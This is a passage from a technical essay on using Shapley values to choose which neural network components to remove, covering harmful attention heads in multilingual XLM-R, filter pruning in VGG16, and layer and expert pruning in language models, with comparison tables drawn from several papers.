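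Positive values can mislead too. The fifth head in layer six has a positive value for Swahili but a negative one for the other 14 languages. When Held and Yang removed this head and the three others with negative values for English, accuracy in Swahili fell only from 63.4% to 63.3%. Removing the other three may have offset some of the loss from removing this one, but its positive value was still a poor predictor of the overall change.

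Removing the lowest k components lets the engineer choose the size of the repair. Held and Yang removed heads in order of value and found that accuracy stayed above its original level for the first six. A gradient ranking did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone. One likely reason is that their truncation ignored networks that small. The ranking alone also doesn't show how many of the lowest k were selected by mistake. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) similarly criticize the common practice of keeping the top-ranked features because it gives no control over selection errors and ignores the randomness in the data and estimates.

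Re-estimating after each removal accounts for how that removal changes the values of the remaining components. In the overshoot game, E's value rises from −1 to +5 once D is gone, so the engineer keeps E. But removing seven heads this way and confirming that none with negative values remain would take eight rounds of estimation, or about 27 days at 3.4 days each. When pruning for size, Ancona and colleagues use a faster compromise, pruning one layer at a time and computing each layer's values after pruning the previous one.

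The next table gives the final score under each rule. Where D and E are tied, the engineer removes either one first.

| Rule | Correction | Overshoot | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 72 | 62 | 60 |
| Remove all negative values | 68 | 60 | 70 |
| Remove only the lowest value | 68 | 70 | 60 |
| Re-estimate until no value is negative | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| Remove everything whose single removal helps | 72 | 60 | 60 |
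| Remove in order of value, then keep the best network found | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| Best possible | 72 | 70 | 70 |

Removing components in order and keeping the best network succeeds in all three games because the values are used only to propose sets, and the choice among them is based on the measured score. The engineer has to continue past a removal that brings no improvement, or they will miss the shared fault. This rule can still fail in a larger network. If a component like D in the correction game has the lowest value and several harmful components come after it, every pruned network lacks D. Putting the removed components back one at a time would reveal the mistake.

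### The mean plus two standard deviations

Ancona and colleagues score each unit by its mean value across inputs plus twice the standard deviation, and prune the units with the lowest scores. The score is meant to protect units that help on some inputs and hurt on others.

Suppose one unit helps by 1 on a tenth of the inputs and hurts by 0.2 on the rest. Its mean is −0.08 and its standard deviation is 0.36, so its ranking score is +0.64. Another unit hurts by 0.08 on every input, so its mean is also −0.08, but its standard deviation is zero and its ranking score is −0.08. Ranking by the mean ties the two units. Ancona and colleagues' rule prunes the consistently harmful unit before the one that helps on a tenth of the inputs.

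A negative ranking score is strong evidence that a unit is consistently harmful. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, so a unit whose mean is more than two standard deviations below zero helps on fewer than a fifth of the inputs.

But the rule misses many harmful units. If a unit never helps, and hurts by the same amount whenever it has an effect, its ranking score is negative only when it hurts on more than 80% of inputs. Suppose a model would answer every input correctly without a particular head, and the head makes a tenth of those answers wrong. The head's contribution to the complete network then averages −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Treating those contributions as its values gives a ranking score of +0.5. A head that does nothing scores 0, so the engineer would prune it before the harmful one.

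That order is reasonable for someone who wants a smaller network and worries about losing a rare skill, but it is poor for repair, where the fault may affect only a few inputs. The standard deviation measures how much inputs differ, which more data won't reduce, so it can't replace the confidence interval that Held and Yang use to decide whether the average is below zero.

A repair can use differences between inputs more directly if the engineer keeps a component's values on individual examples separate. By linearity, the average of these values is the component's value for accuracy. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep the values separate for training data in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*. They argue that accuracy mixes several roles, such as recognising different classes, and that two items with equal average values may fill the same role or complementary ones.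 They compute each item's value for each validation example, then combine the values using functions with diminishing returns, so an item adds little by helping on examples that are already covered.

Their theory assumes that if an item helps on an example in one coalition, it never hurts on that example in another, and they report few violations for training data. Network components may violate this assumption more often. In the correction game, D switches from harmful to useful when E is turned on, and this could happen on a single input. Anyone applying the method to components should check the assumption first.

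### Giving large coalitions more weight

A common reply to the objection about poor submodels is to give them less weight. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, tested this for input features in a simulation with 100 correlated inputs. They added the features in order of importance and measured how far each partial prediction was from the full prediction. The total error was 1.65 for the Shapley ranking and 1.49 for a ranking that used only the largest coalition size, which was the most informative but also the hardest to estimate. A weighted average, with weights chosen to minimise the error, reduced the error to 0.77.

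The noise is less of a problem for components, because one evaluation gives a head's exact leave-one-out effect on a fixed set of examples. Choosing the weights also adds little work. If the engineer stores each sampled contribution with its coalition size, the same samples can produce rankings under many weightings, and the engineer can then compare the resulting networks.

The best weighting depends on the problem. *Beta Shapley* (2021) found the opposite pattern for training data. Contributions to small coalitions were clearer relative to the noise, and giving them more weight worked better. One explanation is that adding a single training example barely changes a model that already has thousands, while a trained network reduced to a few of its components usually doesn't work at all.

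Of the three games, putting more weight on large coalitions fixes only the correction game. With α = 1 and β = 3, the Beta Shapley setting that resembles Held and Yang's cut-off, D's value in that game is still −0.6. It becomes positive only when β exceeds 4. At β = 5 it is +0.48, and D and E in the shared-fault game still have values of −1.19, so the values lead to the right decisions in both games. In the overshoot game, D and E remain tied at −4.5, so the engineer would still wrongly remove both. If all the weight goes to the largest coalition, the values become leave-one-out effects and no longer reveal the shared fault.

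Guaranteeing that a removal won't lower the score would require replacing the average contribution with another statistic. *MinShap* (2026) uses the minimum contribution over coalitions to find redundant input features, but the maximum would be more useful for a repair. If a component's highest marginal contribution is zero or less, removing it can't lower the score, whatever else the engineer removes. No feasible number of samples can prove that the maximum is zero or less in a network with 144 heads, though a single positive sample disproves it.

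### A procedure for choosing the set

No rule based on Shapley values alone is safe, so the engineer has to test the network that remains after the proposed removals. Picking the best of many networks on the same examples exaggerates the gain, because some of them score well by luck. The final test therefore needs fresh data.

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts: one for estimating values, one for choosing the set, and one for the final test.
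2. On the first part, estimate the Shapley values and measure every leave-one-out effect. List the components whose values are confidently negative, and add any whose single removal clearly helps.
3. On the second part, remove the listed components one at a time, starting with the lowest value, and record the score after each removal. Continue to the end of the list even if the score stalls or dips. With seven candidates there are only 128 possible sets, so it is quicker to test them all directly than to re-estimate any values.
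4. Take the best network found, including the complete one. Put each removed component back in turn, and leave it in if the score doesn't fall.
5. On the third part, compare the repaired network once with the complete network and with several networks that have lost the same number of random components. Check any other languages, groups or tasks that the network has to serve.
6. Keep the complete network if the improvement does not hold up.

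The final test set should be large. Suppose a repair changes 20 answers out of 512, making 14 right and 6 wrong. Accuracy rises by 1.6 points, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. With 5,000 examples and the same proportions, such a split would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

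## Pruning to make a network smaller

An engineer who prunes a network to make it smaller removes mostly useful components. A working image classifier doesn't contain enough harmful filters to make up half its size, so the engineer needs a ranking that identifies the filters whose removal does the least damage. Whether a Shapley value is positive or negative therefore matters less than it does in a repair. A Shapley ranking is worth the extra computation only if pruning with it produces a better network than pruning with a ranking that takes seconds to compute.

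### Image classifiers with little data

Ancona and colleagues tested this on VGG16, which they had trained to 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took each layer separately, removed its filters one by one in the order given by each metric, and recorded the test loss after every removal. The average rise in loss, which they call the area under the curve, is

$$\text{loss area}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_l^{\,i}-\mathcal{L}\bigr)$$

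where $N$ is the number of filters in all the layers, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the complete network, and $\mathcal{L}_l^{\,i}$ is the loss after the first $i$ filters of layer $l$ are gone. A good ranking leaves the important filters until last, so its loss area is small. They repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
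| Activity rate (APoZ) | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Weight norm | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Taylor | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Shapley | 0.11 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the four low-compute metrics that failed on the four-unit network did little or no better than random order. The Shapley ranking reduced the damage by about a third. However, the loss area counts every stage of pruning equally, including stages where a layer has almost no filters left, so it doesn't measure how much an engineer gains when pruning a realistic number of filters.

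A second experiment tested realistic amounts of pruning, with only 100 test images set aside to compute the rankings. Ancona and colleagues pruned one layer after another without fine-tuning and measured accuracy on the remaining test images. They left the first four convolutional layers alone because these have few filters and pruning them greatly reduces accuracy while saving little. They removed 25% or 50% of the units from the CIFAR-10 network, and 20% or 40% from a larger VGG16 network that classifies 200 bird species.

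The Shapley ranking gave the best accuracy in all four cases, but the second-best method varied. Random choice came second for the smaller cut on CIFAR-10 but did badly on the bird images. The Taylor score came second on the bird images but was only average on CIFAR-10. Someone with 100 images can't easily find out which quick-to-compute metric suits a particular network, so the Shapley ranking's consistency is useful in itself.

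### What fine-tuning does to the differences

Given enough data and training time, networks recover equally well from pruning no matter which metric is used to choose the filters, even if they are chosen at random. Mittal and colleagues found this in 2019. Ancona and colleagues later saw the same pattern, with the differences between metrics shrinking as they used more data for fine-tuning.

This is expected, because fine-tuning changes the weights that a Shapley calculation holds fixed. If an engineer removes a fixed share of each layer, every ranking also leaves a network of the same shape. The rankings then differ only in the weights that fine-tuning starts from, and those starting weights matter less after a long training run.

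In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They then removed half of its parameters with each of six methods, none of which uses Shapley values, and retrained each smaller model on another 50 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks ranged from 64.4% to 68.1%, and much of that range reflects the size of the parts removed. Deleting whole layers gave the lowest accuracy and deleting individual weights the highest. Methods that remove similar parts had similar results. Two that make the layers narrower reached 66.3% and 66.5%, and two that delete individual weights without restriction reached 67.5% and 68.1%. After this much retraining, a better ranking of the parts to remove would probably improve accuracy only slightly.

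Inherited weights help less when the network they are compared with trains for longer, or when more of the original model is removed. Networks of the same shapes that started from random weights and trained on the same 50 billion tokens scored 3.7 to 8.8 points lower than the pruned ones. But when Xu and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network on all 250 billion tokens, it reached 66.2%, compared with 64.4% for the model pruned by whole layers. With equal retraining, the advantage of pruning also shrank as more parameters were removed, and it had nearly vanished at 81%.

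Lighter fine-tuning can also change which ranking works best. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) compares ways of choosing which layers to remove when the engineer fine-tunes with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One ranking is meant to limit the initial damage and uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With a quarter of the model removed, the best method was to delete layers from the end of the network, without considering the initial damage. It beat the perplexity ranking, which came second, by an average of 5.30% over four models.

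### How close a ranking comes to the best choice

In very small layers, an engineer can find the best set of channels by testing every set. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, did this for two layers of a reduced LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. The layers have 10 and 20 channels. For each set size from one to five, they found the best channels to remove and the best channels to keep if only that many could remain. They then measured how much these sets overlapped with the channels chosen using each ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1.

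They estimated Shapley values from random orders and also by regression, which looks for one number $\phi_j$ per channel so that the numbers of the channels left on add up to the score as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S}k(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weights $k(S)$ are largest for very small and very large coalitions. If the fit covers all coalitions and matches the empty and the complete layer exactly, its solution is the Shapley values. In practice, the engineer fits only a sample of coalitions.

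| Ranking | Remove, 10 channels | Remove, 20 channels | Keep, 10 channels | Keep, 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.916 | 0.330 | 0.702 | 0.332 |
| Shapley, random orders | 0.918 | 0.372 | 0.676 | 0.452 |
| Shapley, regression | 0.916 | 0.330 | 0.678 | 0.398 |
| Shapley, exact | 0.944 | – | 0.688 | – |
| Best possible ranking | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.874 | 0.600 |

For removing a few channels, leave-one-out effects did almost as well as estimated Shapley values in both layers. The difference was clearest when only a few of the 20 channels remained, with Shapley values estimated from random orders reaching 0.452 and leave-one-out effects 0.332. This is as expected, because a leave-one-out effect is measured in a nearly complete layer and gives little information about a layer reduced to five channels. Adamczewski and colleagues recommend leave-one-out effects when computing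 time is short and Shapley estimates for larger layers.

The last row shows a limit on any ranking. If the best single channel to remove is channel 5 and the best pair is channels 2 and 7, no fixed order gives both. In the 20-channel layer, the best possible order reached only 0.74 for removal.

Adamczewski and colleagues also pruned full-sized networks and retrained them on the whole training set. They cut VGG16 from 15 million parameters to 0.68 million, and its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.36% to 7.91%. On ImageNet, they removed 58% of the arithmetic in ResNet-50 and reached an error of 25.2%. A method based on random channel pruning reached the same error after removing 49%, and another method, ResRep, reached 23.9% after removing 55%. These results show that Shapley pruning is competitive, but they don't show how much the ranking contributes, because the methods differ in other ways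 too. Adamczewski and colleagues also report only the best of their three approximations for each network, which favours their method.

### Using layer values to set pruning budgets

In language models, an engineer can use Shapley values to decide how much to remove from each layer, then choose the individual weights with a metric that takes less compute. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, switch off some of a model's layers and score what remains as 1 divided by its perplexity. To estimate a layer's Shapley value, they switch layers on and off only within a window around it, usually three to seven layers wide, and keep the rest on. With a window of five, the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B take about 500 evaluations, and at least 27 layers are always on.

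They turn each layer's value $\hat\phi_t$ into a sparsity $\rho_t$, the share of the layer's weights to delete:

$$\rho_t=\rho-a_t+\bar a,\qquad a_t=2\lambda\,\frac{\hat\phi_t-\hat\phi_{\min}}{\hat\phi_{\max}-\hat\phi_{\min}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the target for the whole model, $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_t$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the target is 70% and the values are spread evenly between the lowest and the highest, the layer with the lowest value loses 80% of its weights and the layer with the highest loses 60%. Adding $\bar a$ keeps the average at 70%.

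Sun and colleagues intend every layer to stay within $\lambda$ of the target, but the formula guarantees this only when $\bar a$ equals $\lambda$. If one layer has a very high value and the other 31 are all close to the minimum, that layer loses about 51% and the others about 71% each. Engineers should check the budgets before using them, because a single outlier can end up with a budget outside the intended range and leave the other layers with almost equal ones.

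Sun and colleagues use existing methods to choose which weights to remove. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, and SparseGPT chooses weights so that each layer's output can be reconstructed closely. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at 70% sparsity.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
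| Complete model | 5.68 | 5.09 | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Wanda, equal budgets | 70.84 | 41.10 | 57.20 | 34.06 |
| Wanda, Shapley budgets | 34.95 | 15.92 | 29.56 | 20.46 |
| SparseGPT, equal budgets | 18.42 | 13.74 | 17.87 | 14.39 |
| SparseGPT, Shapley budgets | 15.10 | 11.06 | 14.84 | 12.48 |

The Shapley budgets helped in every case, often a great deal. But switching from Wanda to SparseGPT helped more than the budgets in all four models, so the choice of which weights to remove should come first. At 50% sparsity, however, there was little left to gain. The budgets lowered Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-7B only from 7.09 to 7.06, and raised it slightly on LLaMA2-7B. With SparseGPT on the smaller OPT-2.7B, they raised perplexity from 12.06 to 12.98. OWL, which sets the budgets from outliers in each layer, also made almost no difference to Wanda on the two LLaMA models.

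Sun and colleagues also tried a Shapley estimator that isn't restricted to a window. It gave slightly worse results, with a perplexity of 7.11 for Wanda on LLaMA-7B. This fits the earlier finding that coalitions close to the complete network can be more useful for pruning than the full Shapley average.

### Removing whole layers

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* shows a tradeoff between performance and speed when 37.5% of LLaMA-2-7B is pruned. Deleting individual weights with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 13.6 and a response time of 3.3 seconds. Deleting 12 of the 32 layers cut the response time to 2.2 seconds but raised perplexity to 38.1.

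Layers interact, so the two that matter least individually need not be the best pair to remove. The paper illustrates this with perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books:

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.985 |
| 10 | 14.992 |
| 11 | 15.015 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.454 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.428 |

Removing the two individually least important layers, 27 and 10, gives a perplexity of 15.454. Removing layer 27 first and then retesting the rest leads to the same pair. Removing layers 10 and 11 instead gives a better perplexity of 15.428, though only by 0.2%. The example shows that single-layer tests can miss the best pair, but it doesn't show that Shapley values find it. Layers 10 and 11 are not the first two that the method removes in any of the four transformers the paper prunes.

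The method has two stages. In the first, the engineer draws 8,000 random masks, each a list of which layers stay on, and measures the model's perplexity with each mask. For a 32-layer model, the masks are split equally among those that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 layers. A mask's score is the complete model's perplexity divided by the masked model's, so a mask that doubles perplexity scores 0.5. The calibration text is only ten passages of up to 128 tokens each.

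In the second stage, the engineer trains a surrogate, a small network that predicts the score from the mask. It has 32 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output, for a total of about 2,200 weights. The engineer then draws 80,000 masks and uses the surrogate to predict the score with each layer on and off. A layer's estimated value is the average difference between the two predictions, and the engineer prunes the layers with the lowest values first.

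These averages are not strictly Shapley values, because all the masks keep more than half of the layers. They resemble Held and Yang's truncated values. The restriction lowers perplexity. After 12 removals, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 38.1 with these masks and 74.4 with masks that kept 30, 16, 14, 12 or 10 layers.

The surrogate explains about 94% of the variance in the scores of new masks of the same sizes. That figure drops to 25% when three of the five sizes change to 16, 14 and 12 layers, so the engineer has to train it on masks that keep about as many layers as the pruned model will. The 94% may also overstate how well the surrogate identifies the layers that matter. A model with 30 layers usually beats one with 18, so a surrogate could explain much of the variance from the number of layers alone.

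Each stage takes about 15 minutes on one V100 GPU. Without the surrogate, the same calculation would take about 160 hours according to the paper's table of computing times, or 320 according to its text. The 8,000 measured scores could also be used directly in the regression that Adamczewski and colleagues used, without a surrogate.

The main competing methods are much simpler. SLEB removes one layer at a time and rescores the remaining layers after each removal. ShortGPT compares each layer's input with its output and removes the layers that change their input least. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 without fine-tuning.

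| Model | Layers removed | SLEB | ShortGPT | Shapley with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6 | 19.5 | 36.4 | 18.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 9 | 27.5 | 82.0 | 24.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 12 | 58.1 | 158.0 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3 | 20.4 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6 | 33.6 | 84.6 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 9 | 63.8 | 2,550 | 45.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 12 | 126.9 | 15,139 | 304.5 |

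The Shapley method beat ShortGPT in all eight cases and SLEB in six. SLEB did better when LLaMA-2-7B was pruned least and when LLaMA-3-8B was pruned most, although in the latter case the Shapley method did better on two other text collections.

The advantage over SLEB is most convincing with nine layers removed. The paper reports repeated prunings of LLaMA-2-7B with different calibration texts and numbers of masks, and perplexity after nine removals stayed between 24.6 and 25.8, below SLEB's 27.5. After 12 removals it ranged from 38.1 to 61.9. The table shows the best result, 38.1. The worst, which came from using 100 calibration passages instead of ten, is higher than SLEB's 58.1.

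The methods differed much less in accuracy than in perplexity. The complete LLaMA-2-7B averaged 61.9% over nine question-answering and language tasks. After three layers were removed, Shortened-LLaMA, which removes the layers with the smallest leave-one-out effects on perplexity, scored 58.2% and the Shapley method 57.8%. The Shapley method led by 0.9 points after six removals, 1.5 after nine and 0.4 after 12. After 12 removals, ShortGPT's perplexity was four times that of the Shapley method, but its accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 39.5%. A large improvement in perplexity may therefore make very little difference to the tasks a user cares about.

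### Values that do not measure performance

Some recent methods are framed in terms of Shapley values but never test the network with parts removed. They therefore need little compute, but their values measure something other than the network's performance.

Zhang (2026), in *SHAPE*, ranks the experts in mixture-of-experts models. For each token, a router in such a model picks a fixed number of experts in each layer. Removing experts saves memory, since all of them have to be loaded. Zhang runs the complete model on 25 examples of a task and counts how often the router picks each combination of experts. An expert's value in a layer is

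$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_i|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{S}_i}\frac{1}{|A|}\bigl(v(A)-\alpha_i N_{iA}\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{S}_i$ is the set of observed combinations that include expert $i$, and $v(A)$ is the number of times the router picked combination $A$. $N_{iA}$ is the number of different observed combinations that contain the other members of $A$. A high number suggests that those experts also work with other partners, so expert $i$ is easier to replace. The factor $\alpha_i$ scales this correction so that no bracket falls below zero.

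Because of that scaling, an expert can't have a negative value, even if it makes the model's answers worse. A harmful expert that the router picks often would get a high value. SHAPE can therefore help shrink a model, but it can't identify the harmful experts that a repair would target.

In each layer, Zhang keeps the smallest group of experts that holds a given share of the layer's total value, and adjusts that share until the whole model reaches the target size. A layer where a few experts hold most of the value can therefore shrink more than one where the value is spread out.

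On Qwen3-30B-A3B, average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 82.9% to 82.4% with 20% of the experts removed, and to 81.3% with 40% removed. Ranking experts by how often the router picks them individually gave only 57.3% with 40% removed, so counting combinations of experts seems to improve accuracy a lot. EASY-EP, a stronger baseline that uses examples from the task to choose experts, gave 82.4% with 20% removed and 79.1% with 40% removed.

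SHAPE's lead over EASY-EP at 40% pruning comes almost entirely from GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions. The complete model scored 58.6% on this test, compared with 67.7% after pruning with SHAPE and 53.1% after pruning with EASY-EP. Without this test, SHAPE averages 83.6% and EASY-EP 83.4%. SHAPE's gain over the complete model is only 18 more correct answers out of 198, so someone should repeat the test before relying on the result. A smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, lost more at the same level of pruning, falling from 62.1% to 58.8%.

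Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, is even further from measuring performance. The method records which positions in the text each head attends to most and computes

$$\phi_i=H_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}I(i;j)$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$'s record, which is high when the head's attention varies a lot between examples. $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information between two heads, or how much you can tell about one head's record from the other's. The formula doesn't include any measure of how well the model predicts text.

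Adding the mutual information, rather than subtracting it, is also a problem. In the paper's general formula, the value of a group is the sum of contributions from its members and their combinations. If the value is joint entropy, the contribution of a pair is minus its mutual information, because two heads that repeat each other carry less information together than the sum of what each carries alone. Suppose heads 1 and 2 always attend to the same positions, head 3 is independent, and each has an entropy of 6. The Shapley values for joint entropy are 3, 3 and 6, so an engineer would remove one of the duplicates first. Bouchaffra's formula gives 9, 9 and 6, so the engineer would remove the independent head instead.

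The estimates may contain little information. In the first layer of the language model BERT, nearly every pair of heads had an estimated mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. The estimate takes this value whenever each head's record is different for every example, even if the heads are unrelated.

Bouchaffra used a Shapley ranking to remove 20% of the attention heads of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and perplexity rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Random removal, the only alternative tested, raised it to about 38, but was sometimes better for cuts of up to about 12%. The ranking evidently contains some useful information, but showing that it is worth using would require a comparison with leave-one-out effects.

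### When a cheaper ranking does as well

*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing which layers to remove from three language models, using the same score and calibration text for all of them. The simplest removes the layers with the smallest leave-one-out effects. The others search through combinations of layers, for example by removing one at a time or by evolving a population of candidate sets. None of them uses Shapley values, but the comparison shows how much it can help to take interactions between layers into account. The table gives perplexity averaged over three text collections, without fine-tuning.

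| Model | Complete | 7 removed, leave-one-out | 7 removed, best method | 9 removed, leave-one-out | 9 removed, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 10.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 10.3 | 21.0 | 19.6 | 28.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.6 | 25.4 | 22.9 | 32.4 | 27.6 |

With seven layers removed, ranking layers by their leave-one-out effects was at most 11% worse than the best method, and on LLaMA3 it tied for first. With nine removed, it was 10% to 18% worse. The best method varies by column and by model, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which it is. Some elaborate searches did far worse than the simple ranking. For example, removing nine layers one at a time from LLaMA3.1 led to an average perplexity of 49.9.

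The score used to choose the layers made a much bigger difference. When Kim and colleagues used the leave-one-out ranking to choose seven layers to remove from LLaMA3.1, the pruned model had an average perplexity of 21 if they scored layers by perplexity and 166 if they scored them by performance on reasoning questions. With the reasoning score, the ranking gave 62.5% accuracy on reasoning tasks, the highest of any method. On Qwen3, it reached only 55.4%, while removing layers one at a time reached 61.0%. Kim and colleagues describe the gains from searching as marginal, which fits the LLaMA models better than Qwen3.

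An engineer removing whole layers has time to try several methods. Measuring leave-one-out effects for a 32-layer model takes 33 evaluations, and removing 12 layers one at a time, as SLEB does, takes 318. On the V100 used in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, these would take about 4 and 36 seconds, compared with half an hour for the Shapley method. The Shapley method is easiest to justify when many layers will be removed, the model won't be fine-tuned afterward, and the simpler rankings leave a poor model. When only a few layers will be removed, the engineer can usually stop after the first two methods.

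Filters and neurons are more numerous, so ranking them by Shapley value takes more computation. The case for doing so is strongest when there is too little data to fine-tune, which is the setting Ancona and colleagues tested. An engineer who plans to fine-tune can compare rankings most fairly by pruning a copy of the network with each one, and another with a random ranking, then giving every copy the same short training run. If the copies then perform equally well, the ranking that takes the least computation is good enough.

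## Removing attention heads that hurt particular languages

Held and Yang removed attention heads from XLM-R to reduce interference between languages. XLM-R learned from text in 100 languages with one set of weights. Sharing weights lets a model reuse in one language what it learned in another, but beyond a certain number of languages, adding more to a model of fixed size makes it worse at all of them. Researchers also call this interference the curse of multilinguality. Fine-tuning after pruning can make up for a poor choice of components, but Held and Yang left the remaining weights unchanged, so any improvement had to come from the choice of heads alone.

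### Two explanations of interference

The usual explanation is limited capacity. A network has a fixed number of weights, so each new language leaves fewer for the others, and the remedy is a larger network or extra weights for each language. As evidence, Held and Yang cite *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020). Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on English plus one other language and compared them with models trained on the other language alone. At finding names in text, the single-language models averaged 86.9 over six languages and the two-language models averaged 84.7. The training updates for the two languages sometimes conflicted. Some weights mattered to only one of the two languages, and Wang and colleagues suggest these weights as a potential cause of interference.

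Held and Yang propose that some heads specialise in the patterns of one language and add noise when the model processes another. They doubt that capacity is the problem because transformers seem to have heads to spare. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) had shown that removing a single head from a trained transformer usually causes little loss in performance. But a model with spare heads for English may have fewer to spare across many languages. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) reports that removing half of that model's heads at random lowered its accuracy on English tasks by only 2%, while its accuracy across languages on XNLI, one of the tasks Held and Yang used, was much less robust.

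More recent work supports a modest role for capacity. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and fitted the loss on one language with the formula

$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training text in that language, and the other symbols are fitted constants. They found $\phi=0.11$, so adding languages raises the loss of a model of fixed size. They also found $\psi=-0.04$, so text in other languages partly makes up for having less text in the language itself. Covering four times as many languages without raising the loss takes 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total.

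Other studies disagree on how serious the problem is. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, although quality still declined in practice. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) found little evidence that learning a second language harms a small model's performance in the first. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), performance at standardising informal spelling fell by about 40% with 12 languages, even though the total training text grew with each language. The experiment can't show whether the cause was too few weights or interference between the languages' representations.

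Both explanations can be true at once. A network with too few weights may learn to use one head for several languages, and that head may then work badly for some of them. Removing heads from a trained network can show that they are harmful, but not whether a larger network would have avoided the problem. If the specialised-head explanation is right, a head that harms one language should be useful in another, and Held and Yang's data can test this.

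### The experiment

Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R Base separately for two tasks, using only English examples. In the first, XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI has the same examples in 15 languages, so differences between languages don't come from differences in content. In the second task, the model labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. This task covers 13 of the languages, with different sentences in each.

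For each task and language, they estimated the values of all 144 heads from accuracy on 512 labelled development examples and removed every head they were confident had a negative value. They then measured accuracy on separate test data, with about 5,000 sentence pairs per language for XNLI and 500 to 22,400 sentences for tagging.

For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random, averaging over ten networks, or removed the heads with the lowest gradient scores, as in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. The repaired models differ only in which gates are closed, so an engineer can keep one copy of XLM-R and an 18-byte list of gates for each language.

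### Results on XNLI

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the results for each language after Held and Yang removed the four heads with negative Shapley values for English.

| Language | Heads removed | Complete | Random | Gradient | Shapley | Shapley, English values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 6 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
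| Bulgarian | 6 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| German | 5 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Greek | 4 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Spanish | 5 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| French | 5 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Hindi | 7 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Russian | 5 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
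| Thai | 7 | 70.6 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Turkish | 5 | 71.9 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| Urdu | 6 | 65.9 | 61.6 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
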